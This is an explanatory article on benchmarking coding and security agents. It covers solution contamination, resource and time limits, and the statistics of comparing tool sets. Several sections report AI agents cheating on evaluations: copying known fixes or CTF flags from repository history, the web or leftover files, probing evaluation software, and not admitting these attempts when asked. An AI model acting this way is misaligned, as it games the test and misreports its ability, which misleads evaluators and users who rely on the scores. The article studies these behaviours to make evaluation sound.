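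Adams and colleagues discovered this problem when a model in training improved by 20% on SWE-bench Pro over one weekend, to about 64%, without a similar jump on other benchmarks. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* later found that the official versions of all four agentic benchmarks it used leaked solutions through the repository history or web search.

Other leftover files can reveal the answer. CAISI once found that agents had read a Cybench flag in a configuration file included by accident. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes a model that was supposed to write a function but instead copied a finished version that an earlier build had left in a build directory. In another task, the model recovered the target code from a second source directory. The researchers then removed build files, duplicate source directories and installed copies of the target projects.

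Sometimes a leftover file gives only a hint. Jain describes a task about a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing structured data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the installed copy of jq, but that copy already contained the fix. The agent inferred that someone had solved the problem and started looking for the solution.

### How often CAISI found it

CAISI searched its old evaluation transcripts for such cases. Several language models reviewed each transcript alongside the intended solution and rated, from 1 to 10, their confidence in any cheating they found. CAISI reported detections with an average confidence of at least 5, and people checked every case of successful cheating. CAISI last updated its findings in December 2025.

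Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that solution contamination led to a success in 0.3% of Cybench logs and 0.1% of SWE-bench Verified logs. On Cybench's 40 tasks, the reviewers found three cases for GPT-5, one for o3, and none for nine other models, including Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1. On SWE-bench Verified, five models attempted 498 tasks once each, and the only two cases in those 2,490 runs came from o3. Opus 4 sometimes looked at later versions in the repository history, but CAISI found no run in which it read the actual fix.

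CAISI treats these rates as lower bounds, because its reviewers may have missed cases. It also found many more attempts to cheat than successes. But if the rates are accurate, ignoring solution contamination would probably have little effect on a score.

### Cursor's strict setup

An experiment Cursor published in June 2026 suggests the opposite. Cursor makes a coding tool and sells its own model, Composer 2.5, which competes with the other models in the experiment.

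Cursor had an AI auditor read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 working on SWE-bench Pro at maximum reasoning effort, without showing it which runs had passed. According to Jain, 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. Opus found the fix on the public web in 57% of all transcripts and in the repository history in 9%.

Cursor then reran the benchmark in a stricter setup. The agent received a repository with no earlier or later versions and could reach only approved package registries. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

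Cursor's own model lost the most, so the results hardly make the company look good. But Jain uses them to argue for benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's CursorBench, so the company has an interest in the conclusion.

The strict setup removed both the history and most of the internet, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It may also have removed useful documentation. The small loss for Opus 4.6 suggests that the restrictions alone don't severely impair a coding agent, although a newer model might make better use of documentation. The registries stayed open, so if agents could download a later release of the project they were repairing, the strict scores are too high.

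It may seem odd that Opus 4.8 retrieved 63% of its successes but lost only 14 points when Cursor made retrieval harder. The explanation is probably that it could have solved most of those tasks anyway. Let $r$ be the share of all tasks that a model passes by retrieving the fix, and $q$ the share of those that it could also solve without retrieval. If its other results stay the same, blocking retrieval lowers the score by

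$$r(1-q)$$

For Opus 4.8, $r$ is 63% of 87.1%, or about 55%, so a drop of 14.1 points implies that $q$ is about 74%. Scale AI, which created SWE-bench Pro, found a similar result. Its paper *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that a frontier model copied fixes from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved, and that it still solved 237 of them (68%) with GitHub blocked. The other 114 tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, close to the drop that Cursor measured.

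Some of that drop may come from faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. In one such task, the agent had to list installed Mac applications. The hidden test expected the name "Sample", but the instructions led agents to report "Sample.app". An agent would therefore fail if it carefully followed the instructions and pass if it copied the original fix.

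Dan and colleagues found that the main problem in 141 of the 731 tasks was tests with unstated requirements. They repaired or discarded 480 tasks for various reasons and blocked all network access except to the model itself. Claude Opus 5 then solved 99.4% of the remaining 642. Opus 4.8's score of 73.0% in Cursor's strict setup therefore probably understates what the model could do on properly written tasks.

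### Why the studies differ so much

CAISI divided by all runs and Cursor by successful runs, but this explains very little of the gap between their percentages. As a share of all runs, Cursor's figure is still about 55%, compared with CAISI's 0.1%. CAISI's agents also had internet access in their SWE-bench runs, so internet access alone doesn't explain the gap either.

Differences between the models are a more likely explanation. The newest model CAISI examined was GPT-5, from 2025, and Cursor's results vary widely between versions of Opus. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, the strict setup lowered Opus 4.6's score by less than a point, Opus 4.7's by 1.6 to 5.1 points, and Opus 4.8's by 3.8 to 9.1, depending on reasoning effort. But newer models don't always depend more on lookups. GPT-5.5 lost 1.1 to 3.4 points, slightly less than GPT-5.4.

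The tasks and instructions probably mattered too. SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks than SWE-bench Verified, and Gui found that models rarely looked for the answer on easy problems, but nearly every model did on at least some hard ones, even though the environment contained no answer. Jain notes that attempts became more common when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping.

Cursor may also have used a looser standard than CAISI. Jain mentions no human check of the auditor's verdicts, and an auditor could mistake a quick look at related code for copying. But the drop in the strict setup doesn't depend on the auditor, so a loose standard can't explain the whole difference.

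The lookup rate can vary widely even on nearly identical tasks. When Dan and colleagues left the network open on their revised benchmark, 32 of 642 Opus 5 runs (5%) contacted code-hosting sites, and 25 downloaded the task's own repository. Cursor's rate for web lookups by Opus 4.8 was 57%. Opus 5 may have needed less help, or clearer instructions may have given it less reason to look for any.

Estimates of cheating on Cybench also differ. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models web search tools and tested them on 23 Cybench tasks. Without a rule against cheating, 78 of the 210 passes (37.1%) involved it. That is about 15% of all runs, compared with CAISI's 0.3%.

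Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluations may have discouraged cheating in their default instructions. That doesn't explain CAISI's low rate on Cybench, because CAISI says its prompts did not tell models to avoid looking up flags or walkthroughs. Newer models, dedicated search tools and a broader definition of cheating are more plausible reasons for the difference. Kouremetis and colleagues counted searching for a challenge by name as cheating, even if the agent never opened a write-up, and also counted attempts to read flags from the agent's own machine.

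An experiment by Kouremetis and colleagues shows why evaluators shouldn't count every contaminated success as a failure. Without a rule against cheating, Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks, but only eight of them without cheating. When the prompt told it to solve the challenge legitimately and not search for the solution, it passed 20, all without cheating. They estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four tasks by chance, so the increase from eight to 20 is probably real. Evaluators who find contaminated runs should therefore close the leak and run those tasks again.

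### A change in the ranking

Because lookups help some models more than others, they can change which model appears to be better. Cursor's results on SWE-bench Multilingual include several examples:

| Model and reasoning setting | Open setup | Strict setup | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% | −9.13 |
| Opus 4.8 (low) | 79.51% | 74.36% | −5.15 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | −7.55 |
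| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00% | 75.20% | −3.80 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% | −0.27 |

GPT-5.4 led Opus 4.6 by 79.0% to 76.3% in the open setup but trailed by 75.2% to 76.1% in the strict setup. Readers would probably choose GPT-5.4 from the open scores alone but might choose Opus from the strict scores alone.

The strict scores don't show which model is better. The benchmark has 300 tasks, so a gap of 0.9 points is fewer than three tasks, and another run could easily reverse it. Even the original gap of 2.7 points is only about eight tasks. The safer conclusion is that GPT-5.4's lead in the open setup isn't good evidence that it was better at fixing bugs.

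Composer 2.5 shows a clearer change. It beat Opus 4.6 by 2.8 points in the open setup and lost to it by 4.5 in the strict one. Jain lists 18 combinations of model and reasoning setting, and Composer ranked ninth in the open setup and last in the strict one.

Lookups can also exaggerate progress between versions of a model. At maximum reasoning effort, Opus 4.8 was 14.8 points ahead of Opus 4.6 in the open setup but only 6.0 points ahead in the strict one.

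### Searching and rule-breaking in security tests

Lee and colleagues added a web search tool to D-CIPHER and ran it on 180 security tasks from NYU CTF Bench with GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model had up to three attempts at each task. The average solve rate rose from 12.59% to 24.07%.

Much of the increase probably came from published answers. The logs contained 71 cases of cheating, 63 in which the agent copied the flag from an outside source and eight in which it followed a write-up. The higher solve rate corresponds to about 62 more successes across 540 model-task pairs. The 71 cases can't simply be subtracted from the total, because the agent may have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating.

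The agent also used search in ways that few people would object to. On one challenge, it looked up common types of CTF problem, read a general tutorial and applied it to the program it was attacking. The version without search solved the same challenge by examining the program directly.

All three models are old, and the search version began every task with a web search, so the result doesn't show how often a current model would choose to look for an answer. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, has more recent figures, but they cover a wider range of behaviour. It defines cheating as using out-of-scope or forbidden actions to take a shortcut to a goal. This includes searching for solutions, attacking systems that aren't the target and probing the evaluation software for the answer.

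Every model that AISI tested for this behaviour attempted it at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the share of runs with an attempt:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

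These are rates of attempts, so they don't show how much cheating would raise a score. AISI considers them lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed cases. It reviews the transcripts behind its published capability results by hand, and says that to its knowledge no successful cheating has gone undetected in them.

AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and thinks the details of training matter a lot. Kouremetis and colleagues found no relationship either. The increase from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 in Cursor's tests may therefore reflect how Anthropic trained those models, and evaluators can't assume the trend will continue with the next model.

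Asking a model whether it cheated isn't a reliable check. The models in AISI's tests didn't consistently admit their attempts to cheat, and described those attempts as wrong less than half the time. In some cases they may have misunderstood the rules.

### Should looking things up count?

Programmers look things up all the time, and some evaluators think agents should be able to do so in tests. Adams and colleagues call web search a vital capability and argue that blocking it would make an evaluation less like how customers use agents. Lee and colleagues note that human CTF players normally start by searching for relevant techniques and similar cases. A programmer who finds that a library's maintainers have already fixed a bug has little reason to write another fix.

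The usual reply is that benchmark tasks stand in for problems without published answers. A new bug in a company's private code usually has no existing fix to find, so an agent that passes a benchmark by copying old fixes may do much worse at fixing it. The reply is even stronger for capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, because a real system's password isn't published in a competitor's write-up.

Some real jobs consist of finding and applying a known solution. A company that runs an old version of a program may want an agent to adapt a published security fix to that version. An attacker may look for a published exploit that works on a computer nobody has updated. Hiding published fixes and exploits from the agent would make tests of these jobs less realistic, and the tests could seriously understate the risk from attackers.

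The reply also gives little guidance on what to do when an agent finds something related to the task but not its answer. In a Terminal-Bench 2.0 task about path tracing, a method of producing realistic images, Poolside's agent found a small rendering program on its author's website and used it for inspiration without copying it directly. Adams and colleagues were reluctant to call this cheating, because recognising that a new problem resembles a solved one is a central engineering skill.

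Gui tries to distinguish honest uses of repository history from cheating by their purpose. A routine look through the full history counts as honest work even if it reveals later changes, while searching for those changes to find the fix counts as cheating. This is sensible, but an auditor often has to guess the purpose from a few commands, so two careful auditors could reach quite different cheating rates from the same transcripts.

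Tasks without published answers avoid much of this dispute, because evaluators can leave web search on. Lee and colleagues built CTFusion to test agents in live competitions, before anyone has published write-ups. Without the added search tool, agents solved an average of 6.3% of the challenges in five such competitions, compared with 14.4% on NYU CTF Bench. The models may remember the older challenges, or the live ones may be harder, and Lee and colleagues can't separate the two explanations. A live competition also ends after a few days, so evaluators can't repeat the test under the same conditions.

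Tasks built from private code stay free of published fixes for longer, but outsiders can't easily check the tasks or the results. Evaluators who use old public tasks can run each model in an open setup, where it can look up fixes, and a strict one, where it can't, and report both scores. The open score matters more to users who want an agent to find existing fixes, and the strict score to users whose problems nobody has solved yet.

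## Memory, processor and time limits on the container

Which tools an agent can use depends on the container's limits as well as its software and network. Even if a program is in the image or can be installed from a package registry, the agent may not be able to use it. A build that needs 6 GB of memory will crash in a container with 4 GB, and a password search that needs two hours won't finish in a one-hour run.

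### Two numbers for one resource

Most systems that run containers control memory with two numbers. The guaranteed allocation is the amount the system reserves for a container, and the limit is the most it may use. Kubernetes, a widely used system that runs containers across many machines, calls the guaranteed allocation a "request" and uses it to choose a machine with enough free memory, according to the manual page *Resource Management for Pods and Containers*.

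According to Kubernetes on AWS's *Container resource limits*, a processor limit only slows programs down by restricting their processor time. When a container reaches its memory limit, Linux kills programs inside it. If only one program is killed, the agent gets an error and can try something that uses less memory, but the attempt ends if the whole container stops.

When the two numbers are equal, the container cannot briefly exceed its allocation, as coding agents often need to. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recorded memory use every second during 144 software engineering tasks run without limits. The agent program itself needed about 185 MB. Most of the rest came in bursts of one or two seconds, when the agent ran tests or installed packages. In the most extreme task, memory use averaged 264 MB and peaked at 4,060 MB, so even a 2 GB limit, more than seven times the average,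 would have been too low.

Repeated test runs can also leave memory unreleased, up to 502 MB in the worst case Zheng and colleagues saw, so a limit that is high enough for the first run may be too low for the fifth.

Task files often give only one number for memory. Harbor, the framework that runs Terminal-Bench, lets the evaluator decide how to apply it. For a task that declares 4 GB, the policies in Harbor's *Managing Resources* work as follows:

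| Policy | Reserved for the container | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| request | 4 GB | None |
| limit | Nothing | 4 GB |
| guarantee | 4 GB | 4 GB |
| ignore | Whatever the provider chooses | Whatever the provider chooses |

The "guarantee" policy makes the two numbers equal, so it is less generous than it sounds. Two evaluators can use the same task file and still give their agents quite different containers.

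### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic noticed the problem when its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) explains that the company's Kubernetes setup used each task's specified resources as both the guaranteed allocation and the limit. As many as 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. The leaderboard's sandbox provider let containers temporarily exceed their allocation without killing them.

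Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit, keeping the Claude model, harness and tasks the same. The main results were:

| Resources available | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| As specified, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Up to three times the specification | 2.1% | About 2 points higher |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

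On a benchmark with 89 tasks, 6 points is about five tasks. The 6-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01), but the 2-point difference at three times the specification could easily be (p = 0.40).

Extra resources, up to about three times the specification, mainly prevented crashes. The error rate fell by 3.7 percentage points, but few of the runs that no longer crashed succeeded. Anthropic found that most agents that crashed under strict enforcement had not been on track to solve the task.

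Beyond that level, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only another 1.6 points. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, that would explain less than half of the gain. The agents could now use previously impractical approaches, such as installing large packages, starting resource-intensive extra processes and running memory-intensive test suites.

In the task `bn-fit-modify`, for example, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, which represents how several variables affect one another's probabilities. Some models begin by installing the standard Python packages for data science, including pandas, networkx and scikit-learn. This works with generous limits, but with tight ones the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library,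 which needs far less memory.

If the container's resource limits are tight, a model that prefers to install packages will score lower than one that writes its own code, even if both can solve the task. This happens even though the package registry is open in both cases and the install command is correct. An evaluator who saw only the final score might conclude that the first model didn't understand Bayesian networks.

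Other Claude models also scored higher with more resources, though by varying amounts. Anthropic hasn't rigorously tested other companies' models. It also ran SWE-bench, giving the agent up to five times the baseline memory on 227 problems, with ten attempts at each. Scores rose steadily with memory, but the total gain was only 1.54 points, about three or four problems. SWE-bench tasks generally need fewer resources, so a smaller effect makes sense.

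### Tasks with too little room

The audit behind Terminal-Bench 2.1 found the same weakness by examining individual tasks. Terminal-Bench reports that eight tasks in version 2.0 had budgets too small for at least one valid approach to finish consistently. The original task authors had based the budgets on their own use. For version 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues aimed for budgets at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the grader needed.

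For three tasks, the repair changed only the memory or time limits. The average pass rate on one of them, which involves cracking the password of a compressed archive, rose from 75.0% to 86.7%. The other two gained 3.3 and 1.7 points, which could well be chance. The 1.5 rule ensures that the reference solution fits within the limits, but an agent whose method needs more memory or time may still exceed them.

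Processor settings can also cause memory failures. A program that compiles software often starts one job for every processor core it detects. In a container on a large server, it may detect many more cores than it is allowed to use, start dozens of jobs, and run out of memory. For this reason, the AI company Z.ai reduced the number of visible cores in one task during an earlier repair of Terminal-Bench 2.0. After the later audit, that task's pass rate rose from 5.0% to 69.2%, but Buchanan and colleagues had also changed its instructions and tests, so the limits' contribution is unknown.

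### Time limits

Agents fail much more often by running out of time than by running out of memory. When Buchanan and colleagues tested agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1, more than half of the failed attempts ended in a timeout. The share ranged from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI to 68% with Claude Code, although each harness ran different models. The grader still checks the files an agent leaves behind after a timeout, and 11.8% of the timed-out attempts passed.

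The researchers then raised the time limits to up to 32 times the original. Under the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus 2, and GPT-5.4 mini scored about 30 points higher. With the longest limits, the gap closed for GPT-5.4 and shrank to 5 points for the mini version. Codex's advantage therefore came mostly from speed. Some of the 22-point spread between the Claude Opus 4.6 leaderboard entries mentioned earlier may have the same cause.

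Smaller models such as Qwen 3.5 27B solved more tasks as the time limit rose, but levelled off at a lower share than the strongest models. A failure that remains after such a large increase is much better evidence of a missing skill than an ordinary timeout is.

The clock also runs while the model is producing text, so a slow connection or a busy server can lower the score. Anthropic has noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably for this reason, but hasn't measured the effect. A company testing its own model can reserve hardware, which outside evaluators usually can't do, though they can spread their runs over several days. Because Terminal-Bench has time limits, *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) specifies that its agents used a fast tier of service for that benchmark, but the experimenters didn't measure the effect on scores.

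Longer time limits can help one model more than another. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that the model scored 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the standard time limits. It scored 92.1% with four-hour limits, roughly four times the original, and the task repairs from version 2.1. GPT-5.4 in Codex rose from 68.3% to 75.3%, so Mythos Preview's lead grew from 13.7 points to 16.8. Because the limits and the tasks changed together, these results can't show how much of either gain came from extra time.

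The eight-hour limit in Terminal-Bench 4.0 is long enough that frontier models now rarely or never run out of time, according to Terminal-Bench. Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes did. It used 21.6 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5.

### Parallel runs and different machines

Evaluators usually run many attempts at once. An example in Harbor's documentation runs 32 on rented cloud sandboxes, which is practical because the agents spend much of their time waiting for the model. On a single server, memory is likely to run out before processor capacity. Zheng and colleagues estimate that 128 GB of memory is enough for 32 to 64 agents if each can peak at 2 to 4 GB, and that this many agents would use less than 36% of the team's 24-core processor.

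Fitting more agents onto a server relies on their peaks in resource use not coinciding. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* ran at most four Terminal-Bench agents at a time on a server with 64 GB, with nothing else running. Justin Bauer, a reviewer for Terminal-Bench, ran the reference solutions in parallel and back to back, which exposed failures that a single clean run would have missed. This check is cheap because it doesn't require a model.

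The type of machine affects speed too. In *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026) timed the same commands on single containers, hosted sandboxes, Kubernetes containers and virtual machines. They work for Daytona, which sells hosted sandboxes. Start-up times differed by a factor of up to 110. A sequence of 150 actions took 42.5 seconds on the slowest option and 23.4 seconds on the fastest, not counting the model's own time.

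A difference of 19 seconds hardly matters in an eight-hour run, but it is 6% of the 300 seconds that Iordache allowed for each cryptography attempt. Graviet and colleagues measured only time, so the effect on solve rates is uncertain, though it probably depends on how many attempts finish close to the limit.

Comparing processors is harder with live agents, because the agents may choose different commands each time. *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (2026) avoids this by replaying recorded Terminal-Bench runs with controlled processor allocations. Replays can show how much a machine delays the agent's work, but not whether the agent would have changed its approach because of the delay.

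### A flaw or a test of economy?

Tight limits are sometimes an intended part of a benchmark's test. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026), agents try to make a group of connected services respond faster. They may merge or split services only if the total stays within the original processor and memory budget. Without that rule, an agent could improve its result just by giving the services more hardware.

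*Accelerate Bench* (2026), which also tests whether agents can make programs faster, scores the final submission as usual if the agent causes its container to run out of memory. It excludes the run if an outside service or the infrastructure interrupts it. This rule is reasonable when memory is part of the challenge and the limit leaves room for short peaks in memory use.

A tight limit is harder to justify for a task such as fitting a Bayesian network. A user who needs the result probably won't care whether the agent installed pandas, and may well have a computer with enough memory for it. The limit then mainly tests whether the model's usual first approach happens to use little memory. Anthropic considers it legitimate to test both economy and the ability to exploit generous resources, but warns that a single score is hard to interpret if nobody knows which of the two it measures.

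An evaluator who wants to test how sparingly an agent uses resources should at least tell the agent its limits. An agent told it has 2 GB of memory can avoid a large installation. Without that information, it may exceed the limit before it can adapt, and its container crashes. Killing only the program that used too much memory also helps, because the agent can then recover and try a method that needs less.

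Tight limits make sense when the deployed product has them, but a risk assessor should set generous limits, because an attacker can rent a larger machine or let the agent run overnight.

### Setting a floor and a ceiling

Anthropic recommends specifying two numbers for each task: a guaranteed allocation (the floor) and a higher limit (the ceiling) at which the system kills the container. Evaluators should choose them so that scores at the floor and the ceiling differ only by noise. The gap lets a container briefly exceed its guaranteed allocation, while the ceiling stops evaluators from raising scores by using larger machines.

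For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a ceiling of three times the specification met this standard. It removed almost two-thirds of the infrastructure errors without a statistically significant change in the score. Other benchmarks will need their own tests, because this ceiling may be too low or too high for their tasks.

If an evaluator runs too few attempts, even a large difference in scores can fall within noise. The evaluator should first decide how large a difference would matter and then run enough attempts to detect it. Even in Anthropic's experiment, scores did not change significantly up to three times the specification, but that doesn't prove the extra resources had no effect.

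Limits can still affect results even when scores at the floor and the ceiling agree. The Claude model scored almost 4 points higher with no limit than at the recommended ceiling. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team first ran tasks with ample resources, then chose settings that didn't affect the results. That approach is better for measuring ability, while a ceiling close to the floor keeps some pressure on the agent to use resources economically.

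Anthropic advises readers to doubt leads of less than 3 points until they know that the evaluators used matching setups. Moderate differences in resources changed its Terminal-Bench scores by almost 2 points, on top of ordinary sampling error. A 3-point threshold may be too low for single runs, since *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports differences of 2.2 to 6.0 points between identical runs on SWE-bench Verified. Larger leads can come mostly from speed, as Codex's 20-point lead over Terminus 2 did under the standard time limits.

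## How to measure the effect of a tool set

To find out how much a tool changes a score, an evaluator has to run the same model on the same tasks with and without the tool. Another model may gain more, gain less or lose, so a useful experiment includes at least two models.

### Effects and interactions

Write $S(m, t)$ for the expected solve rate of model $m$ with tool set $t$, meaning the average score over a very large number of runs. If $t_1$ is the tool set $t_0$ with one tool added, the effect of that tool on model $m$ is

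$$E(m) = S(m, t_1) - S(m, t_0)$$

The average effect is the mean of $E(m)$ over the models tested. The interaction between two models, A and B, is the difference between their effects:

$$I = E(B) - E(A)$$

Suppose an evaluator tests two models on reverse-engineering tasks, with and without a decompiler in the image:

| Model | Without decompiler | With decompiler | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|
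| A | 40% | 46% | +6 |
| B | 34% | 52% | +18 |
| Average | 37% | 49% | +12 |

Model A leads by 6 points without the decompiler, and model B leads by 6 with it. The interaction is the change in the gap between them, which is 12 points. The ranking reverses when the interaction favours the model that is behind and is larger than its deficit. A large average effect alone can't reverse the ranking, because A would still lead by 6 if both models had gained 12 points.

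Some interactions between model and tool set appear only because the stronger model has little left to gain, as on XBOW. Harder tasks would show whether the tool set's effect really differs between models.

The effect of a tool also depends on what else is in the tool set. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, of which it solved 35 or 36. Removing only the file-editing tools or only the shell changed the result by no more than one task. The agent can change files with either. Without both, it would presumably solve nothing, because it couldn't change the code.

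### Changing several things at once

If a team moves from Ubuntu to Kali, rewrites its prompt and switches harness all at once, a 10-point rise in its score doesn't show how much Kali helped. Kali may have added 15 points while the new prompt lowered the score by 5, or the harness may have caused the whole rise. The team has measured only one difference, but explaining the scores for all eight combinations of old and new settings takes seven numbers besides the starting score: an effect for each change, an interaction for each pair, and one for all three together.

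A full factorial design for three changes runs all eight combinations. Making one change at a time from the old setup takes only four runs, but it misses interactions between the changes, which can account for most of the result.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example from a benchmark for downloading and cleaning trade records. In the original harness, ordinary code retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the records, leaving the model little to do. The original grader checked the submission's format but not whether the records were correct. The researchers tested seven models on one task, with five runs for each combination of harness and grader.

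With the original harness, all seven models tied under either grader, so replacing only the grader would have made them look equally good. Replacing only the harness separated the models, but the original grader gave Llama 3.3 70B a score of 0.523 for submissions that were entirely wrong. With both replaced, four models scored a perfect 1 and two scored 0.

When evaluators can't run a factorial design, they should change only the tool set. In its comparison of harnesses, *MedicalHarness* (2026) kept the tasks, environments, model version, servers, context window, deadline and random seeds the same. A comparison of tool sets should also keep the harness and the prompt the same. If the prompt needs an extra sentence to tell the agent that the tool exists, the experiment measures the combined effect of the tool and the sentence.

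### Could the Kali gain be chance?

In the Ubuntu–Kali experiment by Merves and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro solved 85 of 200 tasks on Ubuntu and 104 on Kali. The simplest check treats these as two independent samples. The standard error of the difference is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.425 \times 0.575}{200} + \frac{0.52 \times 0.48}{200}} \approx 0.050$$

or about 5 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 9.5 points, from about −0.2 to +19.2. It just includes zero, so the gain narrowly fails the usual 5% test.

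But the samples weren't independent, because both runs used the same 200 tasks. McNemar's test makes use of this by looking only at the tasks whose outcome differed. Let $b$ be the number solved only on Kali and $c$ the number solved only on Ubuntu. Then $b - c = 19$, and $D = b + c$ is the number of tasks with different outcomes. If the image made no difference, each of those $D$ tasks would be equally likely to favour either side, like a coin toss, and $b - c$ would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{D}$. The test statistic is therefore

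$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}} = \frac{19}{\sqrt{D}}$$

The gain is significant at the 5% level if $z$ is at least 1.96, which requires $D$ to be 93 or less. The exact binomial version of the test lowers the limit on $D$ to 83.

The two totals leave $D$ open:

| $D$ | Solved only on Kali | Solved only on Ubuntu | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 19 | 0 | 4.36 |
| 49 | 34 | 15 | 2.71 |
| 93 | 56 | 37 | 1.97 |
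| 101 | 60 | 41 | 1.89 |
| 189 | 104 | 85 | 1.38 |

If success on Ubuntu were independent of success on Kali, $D$ would be about 101. It should be smaller, because some tasks are easy and others hard on either image. When Dhakal and colleagues ran Codex twice on XBOW with no changes, 21% of the tasks had different outcomes, which would be 42 tasks out of 200. Changing the image may alter more outcomes than a repeat does, but $D$ would have to be more than twice that number to fail the test.

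The gain is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain. With $D = 49$, for example, the 95% interval would run from about 3 to 16 points. Publishing the result for each task would let readers calculate $D$.

A paired analysis can help detect small differences as much as adding many more tasks to a benchmark. *OpenGameEval* (2026) compared models on 84 programming tasks, with 16 attempts at each. For a typical pair of models, a paired analysis could detect a difference of 9.2 points 80% of the time, while an unpaired analysis needed a difference of 18.3 points.

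Even with pairing, small benchmarks can't establish small gains. If five tasks change and all of them favour the same side, the probability of a result that lopsided by chance is $2 \times 0.5^5$, or 6.25%, which is above the 5% threshold. With six tasks, it is 3.1%. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) points out that a comparison on 60 tasks with one outcome each therefore can't establish any gain below 10 points. On Cybench's 40 tasks, the minimum is 15 points. Reliable detection takes a larger difference than these minimums. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) compared harnesses on 18 tasks and could reliably detect only differences of 22 to 39 points.

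### What repeated runs add

Repeating a run without changing anything shows how much the score varies by chance. Bjarnason and colleagues, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, did this on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They combined three models, two harnesses and two sampling settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. The gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was typically about 1.5 points.

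One of the sampling settings was temperature zero, which makes the model always choose the likeliest next token. This should remove the randomness, but small rounding differences on the servers remain, and the scores varied about as much as before. In one pair of runs on a Django task, the model's first 93 tokens were identical, but then it planned to search for a particular class in one run and to check the source code in the other. In the first run, it searched one file and eventually put its change in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole directory and solved the task.

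The standard deviation determines how many runs a comparison needs. To detect a true difference $\Delta$ four times in five at the 5% level, each side needs about

$$n = 2\left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between identical runs. With $\sigma = 1.5$ points, that is 36 runs for a 1-point difference, nine for 2 points and two for 5 points.

These figures are for 500 tasks. Random variation shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so a similar benchmark with 200 tasks would have a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, and one with 40 tasks about 5.3.

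Run-to-run variation matters especially to a risk assessor who tries several tool sets and reports the best score. If ten tool sets are equally good and single-run scores have a standard deviation of 2.4 points, the best of ten single runs will on average be 3 to 4 points above the tool sets' true level. The assessor should rerun the best-scoring tool set and report the new score.

Repeated runs can't replace more tasks. Suppose an experiment has $N$ tasks and $r$ runs with each tool set. The variance of the measured effect is roughly

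$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{v_0 + v_1}{r}\right)$$

where $v_0$ and $v_1$ are the average variances of a single attempt without and with the tool, and $\omega^2$ measures how much the tool's true effect differs from task to task. More runs reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both.

Whether to include $\omega^2$ in the calculation depends on the claim. NIST's *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US standards institute that houses CAISI, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If the claim is only about these $N$ tasks, the evaluator can drop $\omega^2$ and make the result as precise as needed by adding runs. The evaluator has to keep $\omega^2$ for a claim about security tasks in general, because repeating the same tasks cannot remove all the uncertainty.

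A common mistake is to count every attempt as a separate task. This makes the standard error too small, as *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for such comparisons, warns. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026) ran 60 tasks three times each and analysed the results as 60 groups, not as 180 independent tasks.

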